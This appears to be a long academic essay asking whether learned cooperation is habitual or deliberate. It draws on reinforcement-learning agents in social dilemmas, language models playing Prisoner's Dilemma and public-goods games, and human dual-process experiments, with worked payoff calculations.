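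Leibo and colleagues' networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and no memory, so they could not carry a plan from one step to the next and had little capacity to form one within a step. The habit reading is plausible for these agents, but because of their architecture, not because Q-learning is model-free. Köster and colleagues' agents are harder to judge because their networks had a memory. They were slow to change conventions, which is evidence against flexible planning, but agents that plan using outdated predictions of what other players will do could also be slow to change. Distinguishing these explanations would require probing the networks for predictions of other players' moves, then changing those predictions to see whether the agents plant a different colour.

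## How learning from reward produces cooperation between artificial agents

A Q-learner can learn to cooperate without knowing anything about its partner's reasons. Suppose two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. But a learner with no memory keeps only one cached value for cooperating and one for defecting. Defecting earns it 1 more whether its partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so it ends up defecting.

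Now suppose the learner remembers the last round, and its partner cooperates until the learner defects once and then defects for good. Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore worth more if

3/(1 − γ) > 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 > 4 − 3γ, so the learner does better by cooperating if γ exceeds 1/3. When γ is 0.9, the cached values settle as follows.

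| Last round | Q(cooperate) | Q(defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 | 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 |
| Either player defected | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |

This learner stores only four numbers, and none of them represents the fact that the partner punishes defection, though an observer might think the learner was honouring an agreement or fearing retaliation. It needs many fresh games to learn these numbers, because a single random defection ends cooperation with such an unforgiving partner.

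### Two players learning at once

In 1996 Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites tested several kinds of Q-learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs above, the threshold for cooperating with tit-for-tat is also 1/3, because defecting once and then cooperating again earns 4 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Q-learners that played against each other had much more trouble. Those that remembered more rounds and explored for longer did best.

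Learning is harder when the partner is also learning, because the value of each action keeps changing. At the start, a partner that moves at random cooperates half the time, whatever the learner did before. Cooperating then earns 1.5 on average and defecting 2.5, so both players first learn to defect. To move away from defection, they have to happen to cooperate at the same time often enough for the value of cooperating to rise, and each also has to respond to defection by defecting. If one of them later becomes so cooperative that it stops retaliating, the other can earn 4 by defecting, and cooperation may collapse again. Throughout, each player's cached values partly reflect how its partner behaved some time ago.

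Michael Macy and Andreas Flache showed in 2002 that even simpler learners, which store no values, can cooperate. Each player had an aspiration level and became more likely to repeat its last action if the payoff was above that level, and less likely if it was below. If both players aspire to 2, they become more likely to repeat mutual cooperation, which pays 3, and less likely to repeat mutual defection, which pays 1. After defecting, they may by chance both switch to cooperating at the same time and continue. An aspiration below 1 would leave them satisfied with mutual defection, while one above 3 would leave them dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation. Macy and Flache found that only a narrow range of aspirations led to lasting cooperation.

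These learners are closer to Thorndike's bond between situation and response than to Q-learning. We therefore can't infer that simple agents have cached values just because they learn to cooperate.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues' agents could not use the solution in the first example, because they had no memory of what the other player had done. Whether they cooperated depended on what each environment rewarded.

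In Gathering, collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. A player hit twice by a rival's beam disappears for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the rival is gone. Leibo and colleagues varied both times and trained the agents for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or when removed players stayed away for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed how often agents fired, it nearly always made them fire more.

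In Wolfpack, the reward for a capture depends on how many wolves are within a certain distance of the prey. The wolves hunted together more often when this distance was larger and when a joint capture earned a larger reward relative to a lone one. Some learned to find each other first and then chase the prey together, while others learned to find the prey first and wait beside it for their partner.

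Leibo and colleagues worked out the payoffs of these games by playing policies from the conditions that produced cooperation and from those that produced defection against each other. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player with an aggressive rival never does. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt.

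Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the environment.

| Change to the agent | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher γ (more weight on later rewards) | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

The effect of γ is the opposite of the one in the worked example, where defecting is rewarded immediately and punished later, so a patient learner cooperates. In Gathering, firing takes time that the agent could spend collecting apples and brings a benefit only after the rival has gone, so a patient agent is more likely to learn to fire. When apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, however, even patient agents had no reason to fire. Leibo and colleagues do not explain the effect of γ in Wolfpack.

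The store of experience held either 100,000 or a million recent steps. A larger store gives an agent more examples of how the other player behaves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves coordinate.

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because defection is the harder skill in Gathering and cooperation is the harder skill in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples almost without regard to the other player, but it has to hit a moving target to defect. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone, but it has to coordinate with another wolf to cooperate. A larger network makes the harder skill easier to learn. If we treat network size as a measure of intelligence, as Leibo and colleagues suggest one might, then more intelligence makes agents less cooperative in Gathering and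 more cooperative in Wolfpack, although both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

These results make it harder to say what habit a cooperating agent would have. A peaceful agent in Gathering behaves much as it would alone, and it may be peaceful only because its network is too small to learn to aim. If it has any habit, it is collecting apples, which an observer calls cooperation because another player is present. The wolves come closer to a habit of cooperating, because their behaviour depends on where their partner is. But "cooperation" here covers both wolves that look for each other and wolves that wait beside the prey.

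### Agreeing on a berry colour

Köster and colleagues' game has 685 berry plants in five colours. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so the 24 agents could eat the most if all the plants were one colour. Each agent earns a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, so groups with different favourites would earn the most from different colours. Agents can recolour unripe berries, but this takes time away from eating.

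When the field started out in a single colour, agents with four different tastes learned to leave it that way, and they ate as many berries as agents who all preferred that colour. They did much worse when they had to create the convention themselves. When the field started with equal numbers of all five colours, even agents with the same taste stopped increasing the leading colour's share at about 0.58. Beyond that point, an agent did better by eating while others planted. With four equal groups with different tastes, the agents attacked each other more and struggled to get any colour far ahead.

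Larger groups could overcome this disagreement. In long training runs with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each group at first planted its own favourite colour. Later the blue group, and then the yellow group, began to plant red, the largest group's favourite. Rewards alone could explain this apparent compromise. An agent in the yellow group gets half as much reward from a red berry as from a yellow one, so planting red brings more reward once red berries ripen more than twice as fast as yellow ones. The agent can learn this from what it eats, without considering the red group's preferences.

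Köster and colleagues also found that when they made one colour brighter, the agents tended to settle on it. This recalls Schelling's Grand Central Station experiment, but his participants had to think about what would stand out to someone else. The agents settle on the same colour because they have similar networks, which all respond more strongly to brighter pixels. A group can therefore settle on the most conspicuous option either by reasoning about other minds or because of how its members' networks process images.

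### Chasers and blockers

Biologists have traditionally seen the division of roles in a hunt, as in lions and chimpanzees, as a sign of advanced cognition. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) tested whether simpler learning could be enough. They trained one, two or three predators to catch a prey in a small square area. Each predator learned separately over a million episodes, using an extended version of the deep Q-network, and treated the others as part of its surroundings.

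When predators were at least as fast as the prey, they nearly always caught it, even alone. When they were slower, lone predators rarely succeeded and groups did much better. To measure the benefit of working together, Tsutsui and colleagues calculated how often a group would succeed if its members hunted independently. If one predator succeeds with probability *H*, then *n* independent predators succeed with probability

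1 − (1 − H)ⁿ

For example, if a lone predator caught the prey one time in ten, two hunting independently would catch it 19 per cent of the time. Pairs of slow predators succeeded far more often than this calculation predicted if both earned a reward whenever either caught the prey. One predator chased the prey while the other took a different route and blocked its escape. When only the captor earned a reward, both predators chased the prey, and they did not clearly do better than predicted. Groups of three succeeded about equally often under both reward rules, partly because they could trap the prey against the edge of the area.

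Tsutsui and colleagues then found that network activity in the predators that shared rewards reflected each predator's distance from the prey, although the other predator's distance was not among the inputs. They also wrote a short set of rules by hand, under which each predator chases, takes a shortcut or waits in ambush depending on which predator is closer to the prey and how far away the prey is. Predators that followed these rules hunted much like the trained ones. The trained predators also coped with prey that ten human players controlled with a joystick, although these players moved in unfamiliar ways.

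The hand-written rules show that predators can divide roles in a hunt by reacting to the current situation, without predicting what a partner will do. They don't show that the trained networks use the same rules. The predators that divided roles weren't in a social dilemma, because they all earned the same reward from each capture and none could gain at the others' expense. The experiment explains how agents can coordinate through learned reactions, but not how they resist a temptation to defect.

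### Testing whether learned cooperation is a habit

All three sets of experiments show that model-free training can produce cooperation. To show that the cooperation is a habit, an experimenter would have to change the reward for cooperating and see whether the agents still cooperate.

Suppose the payoff for mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma falls from 3 to 0.5 after training. A planner that knows about the change calculates that continued cooperation is now worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, while defection is still worth 13, so it defects at once. The Q-learner's estimate for cooperation is still 30. If its learning rate α is 0.1 and it makes no random moves, it will cooperate for another 114 rounds before that estimate falls below 13.

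This isn't quite a devaluation test, because the learner experiences the new payoff while it plays. A planner that slowly updated its beliefs about payoffs would also keep cooperating for a while. Experimenters avoid this problem with rats by devaluing the food while the lever is absent, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the payoff comes directly from the move, so they can't devalue the payoff separately from the move.

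Wolfpack would allow a better test, because the wolves have to find each other well before they receive any reward. After training two wolves to hunt together, an experimenter could run many short episodes that start one step before a joint capture, and give that capture a reward of −1 instead of the usual positive reward. The reward for lone captures would stay the same. The wolves would learn that joint captures are now bad, but would never practise looking for each other. A control pair would have the same episodes with the usual reward. The experimenter would then place the wolves in each pair far apart, switch off learning and count how often they still joined up.

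A planner would now hunt alone. A simple Q-learner would still look for its partner, because the values of the earlier steps would not have changed. In a deep network, a lower value for one screen can spread to similar screens, so the wolves should start far apart. The experimenter would also have to delete the agents' stored memories of earlier hunts, because replaying them could pass the new value back to the start of the chase.

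Leibo, Köster, Tsutsui and their colleagues did not run a devaluation test. Köster and colleagues came closest by testing whether their agents would switch conventions. They drew the 24 players in each episode at random from 12 networks so that the most common taste varied. The agents did not learn to switch, but the berries kept their value throughout, and the agents were still training. Failing to learn a more difficult strategy is also different from persisting with an old one that no longer earns reward. Köster and colleagues write that Hume's rowers would have to find a new rhythm by trial and error if the wind changed. This is the kind of inflexibility a devaluation test is meant to detect, but they did not test the claim in people or in agents.

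Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue more generally for such tests in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. Because many mechanisms can produce the same cooperative behaviour, they argue, researchers should change agents' incentives or beliefs in ways that would lead different mechanisms to produce different behaviour. For example, an agent may help a copy of itself because it values the copy's success or because the copy shares its goals. If the experimenter sets the copy's reward against the agent's own, the agent should still help if it values the copy's success, but stop if it was helping because of shared goals.

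### Language models that reason before choosing

Large language models, by contrast, can write out the consequences of each option before they choose, which is closer to what people usually mean by deliberation. Their cooperation also has a different origin. Before playing a game, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about game theory, whereas Leibo and colleagues' agents learned only from the rewards in one game.

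Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that models cooperated less when they reasoned first. In their main game, four players each decide whether to put their points into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each point a player puts in earns the group two but returns only half a point to that player. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it was made to work through 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation, by about 58 per cent.

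They then compared models built to reason with similar models that answer directly, giving each model 100 trials of each game.

| Models (without and with reasoning) | Cooperation in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in the shared-pot game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
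| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

The Claude comparison is the most informative because it uses the same model with reasoning switched off and on, and it shows only a small drop in cooperation. Pairs of different models may also differ in how their developers trained them. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. GPT-4o was also compared with itself and cooperated far less when it reasoned, but it wrote its own list of reasoning steps from the description of the game. In one example, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so the steps may have pushed it towards defecting.

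Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups that played the shared-pot game for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions fell over time. The models did not know in advance that the game would repeat, or for how many rounds. In a single round, defecting earns a player more, so o1 may have reasoned correctly about the game as the prompt described it.

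### Evidence from newer models

Several studies from 2026 suggest that reasoning does not determine whether a model cooperates. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In single-round games, all the recent models nearly always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

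Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most often, in 71.5 per cent of its decisions, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated least often, in only 1.5 per cent. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell across successive generations of small OpenAI models but rose across those of Google models, so models did not generally become more selfish as they improved.

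de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, about as often as the most cooperative of the older models, which ranged from 43 to 57 per cent. The average hides how much they adjusted to their partners. The reasoning models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with a generous partner and in 18 per cent with an exploitative one.

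De Melo and colleagues also used a game in which cooperating earns a player more whatever its partner does. The reasoning models cooperated every time, and the older ones about 60 per cent of the time. In this game, better understanding of the payoffs produced more cooperation. But the newer models still did better than the older ones when the researchers reduced how much they could reason, so some of the improvement may come from what the models learned in training rather than from reasoning when they chose.

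Planning should also favour cooperation when a game repeats, as in the worked example with γ above 1/3. A fixed chance that the game continues has the same effect as γ. In Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and exploiting a partner gives 3. Cooperating with a partner who retaliates permanently is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is above 1/2, and they set it at 0.8. Across their four dilemmas, repetition raised the models' average payoff from 7 to 59 per cent of the way between universal defection and universal cooperation, and binding contracts raised it to 80 per cent. The models' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly self-interested. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated about as much when the chance of another round was changed to 0.7 or 0.9, but a planner would have no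 reason to behave differently either, since both values are well above 1/2.

Reasoning does not always help language models cooperate in repeated games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds between copies of the same model, with a 99 per cent chance of another round each time. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, models cooperated less when given more of the history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when shown two past rounds, but 21 per cent when shown 80. Replacing the history with an invented record of cooperation largely restored cooperation, so the length of the record was not the main cause of the decline. Removing the models' written reasoning often made the decline smaller.

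These models were instructed to maximise their long-term reward, and with another round almost certain, cooperation served that goal. Their reasoning seems to have focused on past defections and neglected future rewards. Liu and colleagues trained one model on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a single game, and it then cooperated more in all four games. But 98 per cent of these examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

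### When cooperation stops paying

The last round of a game with a known end works a little like a devaluation test, because cooperating can no longer bring later rewards. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation evidently depended on what was still to come. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with them. A model that cooperates to the end might be acting from something like habit, but it might also give weight to its partner's payoff. The last round can't distinguish between these explanations, because cooperation still benefits the partner.

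Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) removed even that benefit in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every copy puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends up below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. A copy that contributes an equal share of the 120 keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each copy keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) units on average, which is 36 when *p* is 0.1 and 4 when *p* is 0.9. When *p* is 0, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so any units contributed are lost for no benefit.

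Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and four contributed even at zero risk. Neutral wording did not change this. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues also asked the models in separate conversations which strategy paid better. Several answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but still contributed about the same amount in the game.

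These contributions resemble the lever presses of an overtrained rat that keeps pressing for a pellet it refuses to eat. They meet part of the definition of a habit, since they persist when no outcome depends on them. However, no experimenter had first trained the models to contribute at high risk and then removed the risk. The models may have been following a general rule of fair sharing learned from human writing, and the standard prompt contained a hint towards an equal split. Two of the five models also answered without extended reasoning, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether deliberation would have stopped them from contributing.

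A model's written reasoning can't show by itself whether a choice was habitual or deliberate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined the private reasoning of models that withheld help even though they would have lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in a task that had no market. This suggests a deliberate strategy, but the paper notes that such reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it. A stronger test would be to have one model play Huynh and colleagues' game with reasoning on and with it off. If, at zero risk, the model stopped contributing only when it reasoned, that would be good evidence that its contributions were a default that deliberation can override.

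## Cooperation by habit in people and other animals

People often share money with strangers they will never meet again, even when nobody will find out who gave it. The psychologist David Rand and colleagues explain this with the *social heuristics hypothesis*. In daily life, people deal mostly with relatives, friends and colleagues whom they will see again, so cooperating usually benefits them. They come to cooperate by default, even in *one-shot* games, which last a single round. If they stop to think, they may realise that their partners can't reward or punish them later, and keep the money.

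On this account, a generous stranger is a little like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. But most tests of the hypothesis are about how fast people choose, and a fast choice need not be a habit. A shopper who sees the same milk at two prices takes the cheaper carton at once, but would take the other if the prices were swapped. A habit, such as driving on one side of the road, can also begin with careful thought. Psychologists call a choice intuitive if it involves no explicit reasoning. Such a choice might come from a cached value, repetition, or sympathy for others that was not learned through reward.

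### Ten seconds to decide

Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published the best-known evidence in 2012, in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. In one experiment, groups of four students used real money to play a single round of the shared-pot game that Li and Shirado later gave to language models. Some students had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Among those who followed the instruction, the hurried students gave more than those who had to wait.

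Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories in 12 countries. Rand helped prepare the procedure. The result depended entirely on which participants they included in the analysis.

| People counted | Extra giving under time pressure, 2012 | Extra giving under time pressure, replication |
|---|---|---|
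| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

Each point is one percent of the most a person could give. Even in the original experiment, the difference among all participants was small enough to be due to chance.

The two rows differ so much because few people managed to answer in time. In the replication, only 34 per cent of those under time pressure did so, whereas 92.5 per cent of the others waited as instructed. Excluding people who didn't follow the timing instruction therefore removes the slow deciders from one group and hardly anyone from the other. This can create a difference between the groups even if the time limit changes nobody's choice. For example, if a third of people decide quickly by nature and give 65 per cent of their money, while the rest are slower and give 50 per cent, the average is 55 per cent. Under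 time pressure, only the quick deciders meet the limit, so the average among those who remain is 65 per cent. In the other group, everyone can wait, so the average is still 55 per cent, 10 points lower.

Counting everyone avoids this bias, because chance alone then determines who is in which group. But Evans and Rand (2018) point out that it also dilutes any real effect, since many participants did not follow the instructions. In the replication, the instruction to hurry raised the share of people who answered within ten seconds from 7.5 to 34.1 per cent. If it affected only this additional 26.6 per cent, and made each of them give 10.37 points more, the average over everyone would have risen by 0.266 × 10.37 = 2.8 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the actual difference ran from −2.60 to 1.86, so dilution is unlikely to have hidden an effect of that size, though it could have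 hidden a smaller one. Many of those who missed the limit had hurried anyway. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, people under time pressure took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and people told to wait took between 22 and 34.

Some experiments with better compliance support the hypothesis. Evans and Rand describe two in which people practised with the interface before deciding, and in both, deliberation reduced cooperation. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) also reported support in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, using tests they designed to avoid the problems of the earlier ones.

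The effect is too small for single experiments to measure reliably, so researchers have pooled them. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand combined 67 studies and found that intuition favoured cooperation. In *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020), Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 people, including those of Isler and colleagues and the 21 laboratories. The experiments encouraged intuition through time pressure, tiring or distracting tasks, or direct requests to rely on it. Across all participants, these methods raised cooperation by 2.19 points, about a third of Rand's main estimate.

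Even this effect depended on six experiments in which people were asked to rely on emotion instead of reason. Cooperation rose by about 15 points in those six, while the effect in the other 76 was 1 point, which could be due to chance. Kvarven and colleagues suspect that people told to follow their heart take this as a request to be nice. Rand had argued that poor compliance explains the many failures to find an effect, but effects were not clearly larger in experiments with better compliance. If the true effect is 1 point, an experiment would need about 50,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

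Intuition may still make some people more generous and others less, so that neither effect shows in the average. Strømland and Torsvik, in *Intuitive Prosociality*, tested several versions of this idea with 1,390 people chosen to represent the Norwegian population. They used a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another. Time pressure had no overall effect on people who were new to the game.

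D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, had 652 people choose among three ways of dividing 96 points between themselves and three others. The most equal division gave the chooser 24 points, when the most they could get was 30. Among people who said they often see things from others' point of view, those who took longer to choose were slightly less generous. There was no clear relationship among people who said they seldom do this. The study didn't control how long people took, so the result doesn't show that thinking made anyone less generous.

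Other recent work suggests that intuition doesn't favour cooperation in general. In *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues had people play Hawk–Dove, a game in which a hostile player beats a peaceful one but two hostile players hurt each other. Time pressure made people more hostile, and having to write down a reason for their choice made them less hostile. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024) reviews experiments on cooperation, altruism, honesty and other social behaviour, and concludes that intuition mainly serves self-preservation. On this account, people intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially if they might be harmed in return), and dislike getting less than others.

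### Why a quick choice need not be a habit

Even if time pressure made people more cooperative, this would show that they cooperate from habit only if time pressure also prevented planning and left only habits in control. There is some evidence for the first condition. In the two-step task, people's choices became more model-free when they had to hold numbers in mind, and *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that planning takes longer than model-free choice. The second condition is less certain, because the task's model-free score has not predicted who keeps working for a devalued outcome.

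The shared-pot game also requires very little planning. Someone who wants the group to do well only has to notice that every contributed cent doubles, and someone who wants to keep the most money only has to notice that they lose half of each cent they contribute. Either person can quickly choose based on the outcome they want. People tend to take longest when they find the options about equally attractive, so response time may reflect how hard the choice was. For this reason, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues treat it as a rough measure of how people process a decision, not a direct measure of intuition.

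A devaluation test would be more informative than a time limit. In a one-shot game, as in the last round of a repeated one, cooperating brings no later rewards but still benefits the player's partners. Giving would resemble a habit only if people kept doing it when it benefited neither themselves nor anyone they cared about. An experimenter could test this by telling players, after some practice, that nobody will receive the money in the pot.

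### Carrying cooperation from one game to the next

The participants in these experiments had acquired their supposed habits before they arrived, so the experimenters could not control how those habits formed. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create such habits in the laboratory. They first had people play a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. For one group, each game was likely to last many rounds, which made cooperation worthwhile. For the other, games usually ended quickly and defection paid better. Everyone then played the same set of one-shot games.

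The people who had practised under rules that rewarded cooperation were afterwards more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness. The difference was largest among people who tended to give intuitive answers in a separate reasoning test. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether people form a habit of cooperating, because the experimenters controlled the training and then removed the reason to cooperate.

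However, the later games differed from the ones people had practised. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a person picks one of two moves, while in a dictator game they choose how much to give away. A learned link between a situation and a response would not produce a response the person had never made, and a table of cached values would have no entry for it. Whatever carried over must have been more general, such as an idea of how people in this laboratory treat one another. Someone who gives because they want to do what is normal is pursuing a goal, even if they learned what is normal an hour earlier.

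The experiment also cannot separate the effect of cached value from that of repetition, because people under the rules that rewarded cooperation both cooperated more often and earned more by doing so. As in the two-lever test proposed for rats, an experimenter could separate these effects by training two groups that cooperate equally often but earn different amounts from it, then comparing how generous they are afterwards.

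Experience within a game can also quickly change what people do. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* reports that people in repeated games cooperated most at the start of each series with a new partner, then adjusted to how the partner behaved. In a related study it describes, people's first impulse was to cooperate, but after playing mostly with defectors, it was increasingly to defect. If a few rounds can change this impulse, it is more like an up-to-date expectation about other people than a rat's overtrained response.

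### Learning when to deliberate

Adam Bear and Rand asked in 2016 why evolution would produce people who cooperate by default and deliberate in order to defect. In their model, two agents meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4. With probability *p*, they will meet again, in which case exploiting the partner gains nothing in the long run. Otherwise the game is one-shot. The agents can't tell which kind of game they are in unless they deliberate, which lowers their payoff by a random amount between 0 and 1.

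Consider an agent whose partner cooperates by default, and defects only when it has discovered that a game is one-shot. If the agent doesn't deliberate, cooperating instead of defecting gains it 4 − 1 = 3 in a repeated game and loses it 1 in a one-shot game. Cooperating is the better default if

3p − (1 − p) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 1/4. Deliberation then helps this agent only if the game turns out to be one-shot, when it can save 1 by defecting. The chance of this is 1 − *p*, so the agent should deliberate whenever the cost is below 1 − *p*. If 70 per cent of games are repeated, it should deliberate in 30 per cent of its encounters and otherwise just cooperate.

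Bear and Rand's simulations favoured two kinds of agent. Agents that always defected without deliberating took over when repeated games were rare. When repeated games were more common, the successful agents cooperated by default and sometimes deliberated to defect. Agents that deliberated to cooperate never did well. Because the model simulates successful strategies spreading through a population, it can explain why cooperation might be a good default, but not how a person acquires that default during their lifetime.

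In *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini simulated 100 agents that each learned from their own rewards and played with a fixed set of neighbours. After every round, an agent compared its average earnings from cooperating and from defecting, and became 10 percentage points more likely to choose whichever had earned more. It did this separately for choices made with and without deliberation. It also adjusted the highest cost of deliberation it would accept.

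As in the earlier model, the learning agents switched their default from defection to cooperation when repeated games became common enough. But they deliberated more often, because they would give up about twice as much payoff to do so as agents that copied successful neighbours. They also needed more neighbours to become cooperative, whereas the copying agents cooperated more readily with fewer. Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to future research.

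So an agent can learn when to deliberate through a simple rule based on reward. But its deliberation is very limited. When it deliberates, it finds out which kind of game it is in, then follows a probability it has learned for that kind, without predicting what its move will lead to. The agent also has no cached values, only probabilities of acting. A choice becomes more likely only if it earns more than the alternative, however often the agent repeats it.

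### Fitting learning models to social choices

Another way to look for habits is to have people learn about others through rewards, then test which kind of algorithm best predicts their choices. In *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition*, Hackel, Berg and colleagues (2019) told 65 people that they were hiring financial advisors. Each advisor always invested in the same stock, either Axiom or Zephyr, and the stocks' payouts changed slowly. There were two pairs of advisors, each with one advisor for each stock. On every round, the person saw one pair, hired one of the two advisors and received the payout from that advisor's stock.

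After hiring the Axiom advisor from the first pair and receiving a high payout, a model-based learner knows that Axiom is doing well. If the second pair comes up next, it hires the Axiom advisor from that pair. A model-free learner has raised only the value of the advisor it hired, so it has no new reason to prefer either member of the second pair. After a high payout, it should therefore return to the same stock more reliably when the same pair comes up again than when the other pair does.

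People used both model-free learning and planning, but they mostly planned, averaging 0.83 on a scale from 0 (entirely model-free) to 1 (entirely model-based). Hackel and colleagues then asked how much people liked each advisor. People liked advisors who could lead them to the better stock. Those who relied more on model-free learning also liked advisors who had brought them high payouts in the past, even compared with another advisor who invested in the same stock.

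This task partly separates cached value from repetition. Someone who only repeats choices would rehire an advisor as readily after a low payout as after a high one, so Hackel and colleagues tested whether the payout had an additional effect. The ratings separate the two less clearly, because people probably hired well-paying advisors more often and the main analysis did not account for this. Hackel and colleagues acknowledge that repetition may contribute to social habits and that they did not run a devaluation test.

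In earlier work, participants chose among partners who shared money with them, some of whom shared large amounts only because they had more to share. Participants later had to pick a partner for a puzzle, where a partner's generosity might matter but the amount they had shared did not. People still favoured partners who had given them more. We would expect this if people relied on cached values, although they may also have assumed that richer partners would be better at puzzles.

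In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020), Patricia Lockwood and colleagues gave people a two-step task in which bad outcomes were painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. People's choices were more model-free when the stranger would receive the shocks. The model-free score in two-step tasks reflects the effect of outcomes, so merely repeating a choice would not produce it. People who plan with a mistaken model of the task can also score as model-free, but they should do so whoever receives the shocks, so the difference between the two conditions is stronger evidence than either score alone. That difference might still mean that people plan less carefully for a stranger, rather than that they have learned a habit of kindness.

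Takahiro Ezaki and colleagues applied an even simpler kind of learning to group cooperation in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016). In repeated group games, many people cooperate more after others have cooperated. In the "moody" version of this pattern, they do so only if they also cooperated in the last round. Ezaki and colleagues showed that learners who know only their own payoffs can produce the same pattern, even though it looks as though people are following a fairness rule and watching what others do. Like Macy and Flache's learners, these learners tend to repeat an action only if it paid more than they aspired to.

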